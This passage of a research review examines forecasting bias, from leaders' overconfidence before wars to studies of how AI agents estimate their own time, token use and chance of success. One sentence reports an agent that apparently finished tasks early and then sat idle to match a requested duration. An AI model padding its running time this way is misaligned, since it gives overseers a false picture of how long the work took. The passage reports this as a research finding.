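The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that errors like those over Iraq follow from ordinary psychology. Most healthy people overrate their abilities, their control over events and their future prospects. Johnson suggests that these illusions gave our ancestors an advantage in conflicts by strengthening their resolve and helping them bluff opponents. Modern leaders have the same tendencies, which are more dangerous where a small, closed group makes the decisions and nobody challenges its assumptions.

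Overconfidence on both sides can produce a war that neither should want. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $15 billion. If each believes it has a 50% chance of winning, each expects to gain $35 billion by fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than that. If each believes it has a 70% chance, which cannot be true of both, each expects to gain $55 billion. No division of $100 billion can give both sides that much, so they fight.

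The main objection is that wars are a selected sample. Leaders who expect to do badly tend to avoid war or make concessions, so the wars that happen are mostly ones that somebody expected to go well. This is the winner's curse from the railway example. Suppose every possible war would cost $100 billion, and leaders' estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $30 billion. If leaders fight only when the estimate is below $80 billion, they start about a quarter of the possible wars. Their average estimate for those wars is $62 billion, so the wars cost 61% more than forecast even though the leaders have no bias.

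Johnson's case studies include the First World War and Vietnam, as well as crises that ended without war, such as Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962. This is better than studying wars alone. But if leaders were more confident in the crises that led to war, selection would also predict that difference.

Johnson and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), had volunteers play the leaders of rival countries and asked them beforehand how well they expected to do. On average, the players did worse than they expected. Selection cannot explain this average error, because every player made a forecast, including those who never attacked. But the more overconfident players were more likely to attack, so selection can still add to the error in real wars. Volunteers in a game, though, risk very little and have no staff to warn them.

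Forecasts made after a war has begun offer another check on bias, as later estimates did for HS2, because selection among possible wars cannot explain their errors. When Baghdad fell in April 2003, General Tommy Franks, who had commanded the invasion, told his officers to prepare to reduce the force to about 30,000 by September. More than 100,000 American troops were still in Iraq that autumn. But this is only one case, and the early cost forecasts for Iran erred the other way. Past wars are therefore weaker evidence of bias than the size of the errors suggests, and experiments provide better evidence.

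### Why operations are harder to check

The small risks that delay a railway or a building mostly arise independently of the schedule, and a planner can estimate how often they occur. In war, an opponent looks for the weakest step in the plan, attacks it, and changes tactics when the first attempt fails. A record of how often that step went well in the past may then be a poor guide, particularly if the opponent has studied the same record.

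The aims of a war also change. The United States invaded Iraq to remove its government and the weapons it was thought to have, then stayed to fight an insurgency and support a new state. Part of the extra cost came from these new aims, as with the safer crossings on the Los Angeles railway, although critics had warned before the invasion that an occupation would follow.

Secrecy hides both plans and outcomes. The briefing that assumed 5,000 troops became public only in 2007, after the National Security Archive, a research organisation, obtained it through a freedom of information request. CSIS had to estimate the damage to American bases with restricted access to satellite images. Leaders may not believe the forecasts they do publish, because sounding confident can help them deter an enemy or reassure troops. This resembles strategic misrepresentation, but the audience includes the enemy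 as well as funders.

No public dataset appears to match operational plans with their outcomes in the way that Flyvbjerg's database matches budgets with final costs. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic source, records who fought, how long wars lasted and how many people died in battle, but not what the planners expected. Official histories and after-action reviews compare plans with events, but one case at a time and without a common measure. Armed forces may hold better records in secret.

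Nobody outside those armed forces can therefore calculate a trustworthy uplift for an AI-written plan's estimate of a campaign's length or cost. Officers can judge whether a model's course of action (the military term for one candidate plan) is feasible and complete, as they do in some of the tests described later. But their approval doesn't show that the plan would have worked, and their judgement may be too optimistic in the same way.

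Checking a model's calibration against the results of operations would take a long time. Suppose a model gives each of ten operations an 80% chance of success when the true chance is 60%. There is still about a 17% chance that eight or more succeed, which would make the model look well calibrated or even too cautious. Ten comparable operations would also be a large sample in war.

Some parts of a plan, such as logistics, are easier to test. Armies regularly move convoys, use fuel and repair vehicles in exercises and wars, so they could log a model's forecast for each task next to the result. A good record on these tasks would make the logistics in an AI-written plan more credible, but it would be much weaker evidence for the assumption that the enemy will give up after six weeks.

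## Do AI agents underestimate the time and cost of their own work?

Researchers have asked more than a dozen models to forecast their own work and compared the forecasts with what the work took. Agents tend to overestimate how long they will take, whereas people usually underestimate. But agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so agents also tend to underestimate what their work will cost.

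### Forecasts in minutes

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on time estimates. It uses 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program from scratch. It tests three agents: Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in the company's Claude Code program, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, running in its Codex program. Both programs let a model run commands and edit files.

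Each agent read a task and forecast how many minutes it would take. In a separate session, which did not contain the forecast, the same agent did the task with no time limit while a timer it couldn't access recorded how long it took. Hiding the forecast matters because some agents can adjust how long they work, and an agent that saw its forecast might adjust its running time to match. When the researchers told Astra how long to spend on a task, its running time typically differed from the request by a factor of only 1.18. In 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, it appeared to finish early and then sat idle.

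| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Average forecast ÷ actual | Typical miss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | about 3 | 3.8 times | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9 times | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6 times | 0.89 |

The averages are geometric means of forecast time divided by actual time, the inverse of the overrun ratio, so a figure above 1 means the forecasts were too high. Sol typically took a third of the time it predicted, while the Waterloo students took longer than they predicted.

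Sol's forecasts miss by more than the others mainly because they are more biased. If its errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, dividing every forecast by 3 would cut its typical miss from 3.8 to about 2.6, which is level with Fable's. (Such a curve implies that 82% of Sol's forecasts are too high, close to the 83% observed.)

The last column measures compression, the tendency to give similar forecasts for short and long tasks. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logs of the forecasts and actual times:

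log(forecast) = α + β × log(actual time) + error

The slope β shows how quickly forecasts grow with the actual length of the task. A slope of 1 means that tasks that take ten times as long get forecasts ten times as long, and a slope of 0 means that forecasts don't grow at all. All three agents scale their forecasts roughly in proportion to the work. When actual time increases tenfold, forecasts increase 7.8-fold for Sol and Fable (β = 0.89) and 13-fold for Astra (β = 1.12). Forecasts with a slope of 1 can still be inaccurate, because doubling every forecast would raise α and leave β unchanged.

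In preliminary tests with the older agents Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19. Both agents tended to forecast about an hour and a half, whatever the task. Opus 4.8 happened to run for 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate. GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too high.

The slopes may overstate how much better the newer agents are. Every task in the preliminary tests was to rebuild a program, whereas the 222 tasks include both quick questions and research projects. Telling a quick question from a programming job is easier than telling which of two programming jobs will take longer. Giving Sol and Opus 5 a program's documentation, or letting them inspect the program with tools, did not make either consistently more accurate, and Sol's forecasts grew longer.

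### Older models and shorter tasks

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) had already found larger overestimates with older models. The 68 tasks were short, such as writing a function or summarising an article, and the commercial models finished most of them in seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o.

Two small open models erred the other way, with median ratios of 0.55 for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 for Qwen3-8B. OLMo's forecasts had almost no correlation with how long the tasks took. They were 1.8 times the actual time for easy tasks and 0.39 times for the hardest ones. A model whose forecasts vary this little with task length can look cautious or optimistic depending on which tasks the researcher chooses.

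Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, in which one task often took two to four times as long as the other. A harder test used 26 pairs with similar durations or misleading descriptions. In 11 of these pairs, the task labelled more complex finished sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two. Random guessing would get two or fewer right only 3.3% of the time, so Garikaparthi concluded that GPT-5 was judging by apparent difficulty rather than by knowledge of its own speed.

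The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Four models took the test, and if all four had been guessing, the chance that at least one would score so low is about 12%. The other three scored 45% to 55%, about what guessing would produce. The models' scores on all 26 pairs, which ranged from 46% to 58%, are stronger evidence that they could not rank tasks of similar length. But the tasks in some of these pairs differed by less than a second, and few schedules would depend on ranking them correctly.

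Another of Garikaparthi's experiments may explain why newer agents overestimate by less. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort, which controls how much it writes to itself before answering, from minimal to high cut the median ratio from 7.8 to 3.8. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to longer runs, which happened to bring actual times closer to the forecasts, rather than to better forecasting. The AgentTime results fit this explanation. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, and Fable, which worked longest, had the smallest bias.

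This also means that bias measured in minutes depends partly on the computers that run the model. If a company moved an agent to faster chips, the same forecasts could become less accurate because the agent would finish its work sooner.

### Forecasts in tokens

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agents could inspect the code and run commands before dividing the work into stages and estimating how many tokens they would read and write. All eight models usually underestimated both, with the largest shortfall in the tokens they would read. Their forecasts correlated only weakly with actual use, at most 0.39.

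Reading costs are easy to underestimate because an agent rereads the conversation at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. The agent reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, which makes 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 over n steps. Ten steps require 110,000 tokens of reading and twenty require 420,000. An agent that expects ten steps and takes twenty has therefore underestimated its steps by a factor of 2 and its reading by a factor of almost 4. (Providers give a large discount on text that the model has read before. Even so, rereading was the largest part of the bill for the one model whose costs Bai and colleagues broke down.)

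Some of the variation in token use is unpredictable. On average, the run that used the most tokens out of four on the same task used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many.

### Asking again at every step

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents do better once the work is under way. They used five models in four settings. They measured cost in tokens for a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a search task (Search-R1) and software bugs from SWE-bench. In the fourth setting, a simulated electronics company called Warehouse, they measured money, weeks and storage space.

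An agent first carries out a task while software logs the resources each step uses. The researchers then show the same model the log up to a given step and a limit on total use, and ask whether the task can still succeed within that limit. The model must answer with either a range for the remaining use or the word "impossible". The researchers compare the answer with what the original run went on to use, and repeat this for every step except the last. Because the questions come after the run, answering them does not add to the run's total.

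For example, suppose the four steps of a run use 400, 500, 300 and 600 tokens. After the second step, the run will use 900 more tokens. A predicted range of 700 to 1,000 would be correct, and one of 300 to 600 would be too low.

Ranges were too low more often than too high in all 20 pairings of model and setting, and at every stage of the runs. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models in each setting. Coverage is for successful runs, and the savings come from stopping a run when the model first answered "impossible".

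| Setting | Coverage of the ranges | Cost saved on failed runs | Successful runs: checks wrongly answered "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 6.5–44.3% | 7–51% | 0% |
| Search-R1 | 0–36.5% | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 8.8–46.4% | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| Warehouse | 17.3–50.2% | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

The very low coverage figures can't be compared with a target percentage, because the prompts asked for a range as tight as possible that still contained the true value, without specifying a confidence level. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested calibration more fairly by asking agents for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the total number of tokens. Ranges given at the start of a task contained the total only 52.7% of the time. Forecasts of the remaining tokens during a run were better, with 77% coverage, but still overconfident.

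A statistical model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on past runs reached 82% at the start and 91% during the run. Its ranges at the start were about twice as wide as the agents' own, which suggests that the agents had allowed for too little variation. Past runs were less useful for predicting a single number in advance. The trained model's average error was slightly larger than that of the best competing method at the start of a task, and became smaller only after the agent had begun work.

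Training can also improve the agents' own estimates, but unevenly. After Lin and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban, its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the actual value rose from 10.5% to 47%. Training the model to give very wide ranges raised that share to about 90% or more, but the midpoints of those ranges were then typically off by about 170%, so they would be little help in setting a budget.

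### Recognising a run that will fail

Lin and colleagues found that agents were slow to detect failure. In runs that eventually failed, after using 60% of the budget, the models still predicted more than 70% of the time that success was possible. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Stopping at the first "impossible" still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings are consistent with late recognition because one early warning is enough to stop a run. If a model has only a 20% chance of giving the right warning at each check, and the checks are independent, it has an 89% chance of giving at least one warning in ten checks.

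Much of the overall savings came from Warehouse, where the researchers made half of the cases impossible by setting targets or limits that the recorded run had not met. The SWE-bench figures are a better guide for someone who pays for a coding agent. Savings on SWE-bench ranged from 7% to 51%, and no model gave up on a run that went on to succeed.

### Why do the time and token results disagree?

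Differences between the models tested cannot fully explain the studies' different results, because GPT-5 overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's study and underestimated its tokens in the study by Bai and colleagues. Whether the question comes before or during the work cannot matter much either. Lin and colleagues also asked for a single total at the start of Sokoban and Search-R1 tasks, and those estimates were usually too low as well.

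Rereading explains only part of the error in agents' token estimates. Bai and colleagues found that agents also underestimated how much they would write, which rereading does not affect. In BAGEN's SWE-bench prompts, only new text at each step counted, and the estimates were still too low.

The AgentTime agents also worked at maximum reasoning effort, while those in BAGEN used low effort or none. Lower effort usually shortens runs, which should make overestimates more common if the forecasts stay the same. Lower effort could therefore explain the low estimates in BAGEN only if it also made the forecasts much lower.

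#### Failed runs and stated limits

Failure can turn an overestimate into an underestimate, even when the forecast is in minutes. Garikaparthi gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six longer tasks, such as building a web page or debugging a project. GPT-5 completed all six, and its forecasts were 5.9 to 26 times too high. GPT-4o completed two, in about ten seconds each, and overestimated the time for both. Its four failed runs lasted about ten minutes each, and its forecast was too low for three of them.

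The limits in BAGEN's prompts make this problem worse. Suppose the limit is 2,500 tokens and the agent has used 1,500. An agent that still expects to succeed should give a range that ends at or below the remaining 1,000. If it then runs out of tokens, it will have used all 1,000, so the range will almost certainly be too low.

This weakens BAGEN as evidence of a general optimism bias, because its count of low and high ranges includes failed runs. There is still evidence that agents underestimate token use, since Bai and colleagues found underestimates when they asked for totals before the work began. Failure probably contributes to those underestimates too, because tasks that all eight models failed used more tokens than tasks that all eight solved, by about two million for Kimi-K2 and less than half a million for GPT-5. The AgentTime figures also include failed runs, but those runs ended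 when the agent stopped on its own, and most forecasts were still too high.

#### Minutes and tokens

An agent can overestimate its time and underestimate its tokens on the same task if it also underestimates how fast it writes. Suppose it forecasts 15 minutes and 20,000 tokens of writing, which implies a speed of about 22 tokens per second. It then writes 40,000 tokens at 80 per second, roughly Fable 5.1's speed in the AgentTime tests. Leaving aside the time its tools take, it finishes in a little over 8 minutes, so it forecast half the tokens it used and almost double the time.

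On this account, the token forecast is the better test of optimistic planning because it does not depend on hardware speed. In the most expensive runs in the study by Bai and colleagues, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, work that a plan written in advance would probably not list. The instruction to estimate stage by stage may have made the omission worse, since people who add up the steps of a plan tend to leave out the same kind of trouble. AgentTime asked for a single number, so the results may also disagree because the questions were posed differently.

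#### Human durations

Time forecasts may be too high because the models learned about durations from text written by and about people. People often write that a job took an afternoon, but rarely how many tokens an agent used. In a preliminary experiment with 4,100 sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a task would take "you", a frontier AI agent, or a skilled human professional. Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Fable 5 forecast that rebuilding one program, LuaJIT, would take 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person.

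The agents therefore do not simply repeat human durations, but they may start from them and subtract too little. This would fit other findings from the preliminary work. On short tasks, neither agent forecast that it would be faster than a person, while on long tasks the agents forecast that they would be up to about ten times faster. Their forecasts were also closest to their actual running times on the longest tasks. But the experiment did not show how the models arrived at their numbers, and it did not time any professionals, so the human estimates may have been wrong too.

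Agents have no internal clock to correct a mistaken initial estimate. When Sol was asked how long a finished run had taken, its answer was typically off by a factor of only 1.07 if it could see timestamps and other clues in the log. When the researchers removed those clues, it was typically off by a factor of 5.4. Before a task begins, an agent has no such log unless someone gives it records of earlier runs.

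#### What would settle it

The existing data rule out a simple difference between models as the explanation for the disagreement, and they show that failed runs and hardware speed can each change the direction of the error. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the unit of the forecast, because none of these studies asked the same agent to predict both minutes and tokens before the same run. A better experiment would ask for both, along with the number of steps, without mentioning a limit. It would also report successful and failed runs separately and run each model at two speeds. If the forecasts in minutes stayed the same when the speed doubled, the agents would not be taking their own speed into account.

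The same experiment could test for the planning fallacy, rather than for bias alone, by giving half of the agents a log of how long similar tasks had taken them. In a small step toward this, Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far it had overestimated one task. Its forecasts for five new tasks were 2.3 times too high on average, compared with 13.2 times for five earlier ones. But the tasks differed, so the improvement may have had little to do with the feedback.

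## How well do models estimate how long work takes people?

If models learned about durations from text about people, they should forecast human work better than their own. The best evidence comes from small software tasks. Models rank these by length almost as well as developers who know the project do, but they tend to overestimate the time needed. Hardly any tests cover work that takes a person longer than a week.

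### Tickets with tracked times

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 tickets (short written requests for a fix or a feature) from open-source software projects. The developers had estimated how long each ticket would take and then tracked the actual time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the ticket's title and description and had to reply with a number of hours and no explanation.

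The table gives two correlations between the estimates and the tracked times. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the estimates, while log correlation also depends on how far apart they are.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Log correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten worked examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concluded that the model's estimates were only slightly less informative than the developers' own. That is fair for ranking the tickets by how long they took, but the gap in log correlation is wider. Based on the squared correlations, the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in log time, and the model's account for 21%.

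The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and how long similar tickets had taken. Their estimates may also have influenced the recorded times, because someone who has promised to fix a bug in four hours may stop polishing after four hours, or round the time they log to match.

The worked examples were ten other tickets with their true durations. They raised the log correlation slightly and lowered the rank correlation. With 1,000 tickets, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.05, so neither change means much. Correlations, which ignore bias, also can't show whether the examples cured a tendency to overestimate. (Choosing past tickets that resemble the new one might help more, an approach described later.)

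The model was more prone than the developers to overestimate how long tickets would take. Its estimates also spanned too narrow a range, with too much time for short tickets and too little for long ones.

Overestimates matter to Anthropic because it uses the same kind of estimate to measure how much time AI saves. Across 100,000 conversations, Claude's estimates implied that AI cut task time by 80%. If its estimates of the time needed without AI were double the true time, the real saving would be 60%. The estimates hardly changed when the question was reworded, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, but they could still all share the same error.

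Current models may do better than the ticket test suggests. Sonnet 4.5's estimates correlated more strongly with the tracked times than Sonnet 4's did, and stronger models have appeared since. Asking for only a number may also have made the model's estimates less accurate. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that letting Claude reason step by step substantially improved its estimates of human time, although the checks for that report used human ratings rather than tracked hours.

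### When is compression an error?

Compression is easiest to see in an idealised case. Suppose a model's estimates grow as the 0.6 power of the true duration and are exactly right for a 4-hour task:

estimate = 4 × (true duration ÷ 4)^0.6

| True duration | Estimate | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 0.33 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 |
| 40 hours | 16 hours | 2.5 |
| 400 hours | 63 hours | 6.3 |

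The 400-hour task is 100 times as long as the 4-hour one, but its estimate is only about 16 times as long (100^0.6), or about 63 hours.

The model's total estimate for a project would depend on how finely the planner divided the work. If the planner split a 400-hour project into 100 tasks of 4 hours each, the model's estimates would correctly add up to 400 hours, but if the planner split it into 1,600 tasks of 15 minutes each, they would add up to about 1,200 hours.

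In this example the estimates follow the formula exactly, so anyone who knew the formula could work backwards to the true duration. Real estimates are scattered, and some compression is then unavoidable. Let F be the log of a forecast and T the log of the actual time. An ideal forecaster has already used everything it knows, so its errors average zero and have no correlation with its forecasts:

T = F + error

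The covariance of F and T is then equal to the variance of F. If r is the correlation between F and T, fitting a straight line in each direction gives these slopes:

- forecasts regressed on outcomes: cov(F, T) ÷ var(T) = var(F) ÷ var(T) = r²
- outcomes regressed on forecasts: cov(F, T) ÷ var(F) = 1

With the model's log correlation of 0.46, even an ideal forecaster's forecasts would have a slope of only 0.21 against the outcomes. Suppose the typical ticket takes 4 hours. Among tickets that turn out to take 40 hours, the ideal forecasts average about 6.5 hours, because most of the descriptions gave no warning of trouble. Among tickets that turn out to take 24 minutes, the forecasts average about 2.5 hours. This looks like severe compression. But when the forecaster predicts 6.5 hours, the ticket does take 6.5 hours on average, so a planner has nothing to correct. (All these averages are geometric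 means.)

The test of bias is therefore the reverse regression, of outcomes on forecasts. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts vary too little, and a slope below 1 means that they vary too much. The product of the two regression slopes is always r², the squared correlation. If a model's forecasts had a log correlation of 0.46 with the outcomes and a slope of 0.4 against them, the reverse slope would be about 0.53. The forecasts would look compressed but would vary too much. If the model forecast that one ticket would take ten times as long as another, the first would typically take only about 3.4 times as long.

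Anthropic found that the model overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones, but this result groups errors by actual duration, which nobody knows in advance. A planner would need the reverse slope, of actual time against estimated time, to know whether to spread the model's estimates out, leave them alone or pull them together. The model's estimates should be more compressed than the developers' because it knew less. The ideal slopes of estimated time against actual time are 0.21 for the model and 0.45 for the developers. Limited knowledge doesn't explain the general tendency to overestimate, since an ideal forecaster's errors would average zero on this scale.

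The same caution applies to agents' forecasts of their own running times. The newer agents' forecasts had a slope close to 1 against actual times, but that slope is ideal only for a forecaster that makes no errors.

### Judgement as the yardstick

In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, used a similar method to study how much time AI saved seven of its staff. GPT-5 read condensed records of their sessions with a coding agent and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the work without AI. METR compared 34 of these estimates with human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated times for another eight from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. The log correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the human ones was 0.83, and GPT-5's were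 within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human ones on average.

METR notes that 0.83 is higher than the developers' or the model's log correlation in the ticket test, but the figures are not comparable. METR compared the estimates with judgements rather than tracked time, because nobody had done the work without AI. GPT-5 also saw the code each session produced, whereas a forecaster has only the request. And a sample whose task lengths vary widely produces a higher correlation than a sample of similar tasks, even if the errors are the same size.

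In most of the 34 cases, GPT-5's estimate was longer than the staff's. METR thinks GPT-5 probably overestimated, because it tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and because specialists work faster than the general "experienced engineer" in the prompt. But the staff's estimates may also have been too short.

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, shows that an expert's estimate can be a misleading standard for judging a model's forecast. A finance professional estimated that the tasks would take 12.5 hours on average, but the analysts who did them took more than 18. A model that forecast 18 hours would have looked 44% too high compared with the expert's estimate, even though it was about right. Part of the difference arose because the analysts had to follow detailed marking criteria, which slowed them down. Their times also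 depended on recent experience, which a task description wouldn't reveal. They built one financial model faster than its complexity suggested because they had just finished a similar one.

Human estimates of small tasks are rough too. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), about a third of human estimates for tasks of a few hours are accurate, 66% are within a factor of 2, and 95% are within a factor of 4. So GPT-5's average difference from METR's staff is not much larger than the usual difference between a person's estimate and the actual time.

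### Story points

Many software teams estimate in story points instead of hours. Story points score how much effort a request needs compared with the team's other work, so two teams might give the same request different scores. Researchers have far more of these scores than records of actual time, so they often test how well models reproduce the scores.

Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, tested four models on 16 projects. Without any examples, the models' scores had average rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.41 with the teams' own. Older machine-learning methods, trained on 80% of each project's data, managed 0.31 to 0.34. Five examples chosen to cover the project's range of scores raised the average from 0.41 to 0.45 for Kimi K2 and from 0.39 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-V3.2. (The rank correlations given for Gemini with these examples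 match one of DeepSeek's columns on all 16 projects, so they are probably a copying error.)

All four models were less accurate at judging which of two requests was bigger when they compared the two directly than when they scored each one separately.

Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, built agents that join a team's estimating session, where they propose a score, explain it and revise it after hearing from others. Developers who tried the agents liked working with them. But the agents learn from the team's past scores, which the researchers treat as the correct answers. If a team habitually underrates database work, its agents will learn to underrate it too. Discussion may not remove the error, since people in the studies of group estimates described earlier became more optimistic after talking a task over.

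Research that scores models on their closeness to human estimates cannot show that a model predicts how long work takes. If a model's scores correlate at 0.41 with a team's, and the team's scores correlate at 0.50 with actual time, as the developers' estimates did in the ticket test, the correlation between the model's scores and actual time could be anything from about −0.6 to almost 1. Shape of Code dismisses such research as fake, which is too harsh, because a team may want a tool that applies the team's own scale consistently.

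Teams that use story points remove some bias when they convert points into dates, because they usually base the conversion on how many points they finished in recent weeks. This corrects the dates if every score is too low by the same proportion. It does not correct for a project with an unusual amount of the kind of work the team underestimates, or for requests that nobody has written yet.

### Inferring time from difficulty

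Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, inferred how long tasks take people from which models could do them. They assumed that a model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The researchers estimated all three quantities from many models' successes and failures on several benchmarks. They then compared the difficulties with human times from 170 tasks that METR had collected. Each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time, so a task that is three units harder should take a person about 11.5 times as long. Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in log time.

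For comparison, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 task descriptions and some reference points, and asked them to estimate human times directly. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs used in the token studies, the estimates varied so little that they barely distinguished between the longer tasks. On Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles, the models ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. The times inferred from difficulty were within a factor of 2 for 92.3% of the Cybench puzzles.

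Both datasets are imperfect measures of how long work takes people. The SWE-bench durations are annotators' judgements, sorted into four broad categories. The Cybench times record how long the first team to solve each puzzle took, so even an accurate estimate for a typical expert would look too long. Liu and colleagues also excluded puzzles that no model had solved, which may well have been among the slowest to solve.

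A project manager could rarely use this method, because it requires many models to attempt a task before anyone can estimate its difficulty, and one of them may have completed the task by then.

Asking models for direct estimates is much cheaper than timing people, and some researchers already do it instead. *WeirdML time horizons* uses models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need for a set of machine-learning tasks, because paying people to do them was too expensive. By this measure, the length of task that leading models can complete doubled about every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. If the models' estimates were compressed as in the 0.6-power example, the true doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

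### Surgery and construction

Hospitals record how long operations take, so models' estimates can be tested against measured times outside software. In *PREBA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to predict the length of operations in four datasets from China, South Korea and the United States. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.

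Without past cases to consult, the models scored between −3.27 and 0.23. In eight of the twelve pairings of model and dataset, guessing the average duration would have been more accurate. In the largest dataset, where operations lasted about two and a half hours on average, the predictions missed by 53 to 64 minutes. The scores rose to between 0.28 and 0.63 when the models received similar past operations and the procedure's usual durations, and the researchers combined the models' predictions with the hospital's record.

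The comparison with the average is a little unfair because the models did not have the hospital's average, which a person guessing it would know. It is still useful in practice because any hospital can look up its average. Larger models might have done better. These scores also do not measure whether the predictions were too long or too short.

Construction schedules would be more directly comparable to the railways and dams described earlier. *CONSTRUCTA* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to schedule the construction of semiconductor plants. The system refines expert-written schedules using information about the site and its activities. As with story points, a close match with expert schedules would not show that the system can predict how long the work actually takes, and the record of large projects gives little reason to assume that expert schedules are accurate.

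### From hours to years

None of these tests compares a model's estimate for a large project with the time the project took. Most of the tasks took people minutes or hours. Ten people working for two years put in about 40,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as long as a 4-hour ticket. Over that range, a slight error in how estimates scale with duration becomes a large one. If estimates were right at 4 hours but grew as the 0.9 power of true duration, a 40-hour task would be underestimated by 21%, which would be hard to notice among the other errors. The 40,000-hour project would be underestimated by 60%.

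METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that some tasks have no reliable human completion times, so METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks instead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* adds that long tasks more often have guessed times.

The errors that affect a project's total also differ from those that make single tickets hard to predict. Suppose a project has 100 similar tickets. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and two-thirds of them are within a factor of 2, as in Shape of Code's figures for people. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a log scale, the project will take about 30% longer than the sum of the estimates, because a ticket that takes four times its estimate adds more hours than one that takes a quarter of its estimate saves. The total will typically vary around that figure by only about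 8%, because most of the individual errors cancel.

A better correlation on single tickets would therefore do little to make the total more predictable. Errors that affect many tickets at once matter more, such as a tendency to over- or underestimate or a key supplier who delays everything. Work that nobody listed matters too, like the trains missing from High Speed 2's first budget. Estimates in the ticket test tended to be too high, but the test can't detect missing work because every ticket describes something that somebody had already thought of. Tracked hours also leave out time spent waiting for approvals and deliveries.

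When a model estimates a past project, its training data may already include the result, as it probably does for the cost of the Sydney Opera House. A fair test would need projects that finished after the training data ends, along with the plans as they stood at approval. Otherwise, researchers would have to record models' forecasts for new projects and wait years for the results.

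## Do models know how likely a plan is to succeed?

A timeline usually gives the time that work will take if it succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a task takes two days and a team repeats it until it works. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, the team needs 1.25 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.8), or two and a half days. If the chance is 35%, the team needs almost three attempts on average, or nearly six days. A team that assumes 80% when the chance is 35% will therefore take, on average, more than twice as long as planned, even if its forecast of two days per attempt is right. The chance of success needs its own estimate, and language models usually put it too high.

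### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. A second copy of each model, which could read the project's code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. Besides the code, it saw only the task before the work began, the attempt so far during the work, and the finished change afterwards.

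| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
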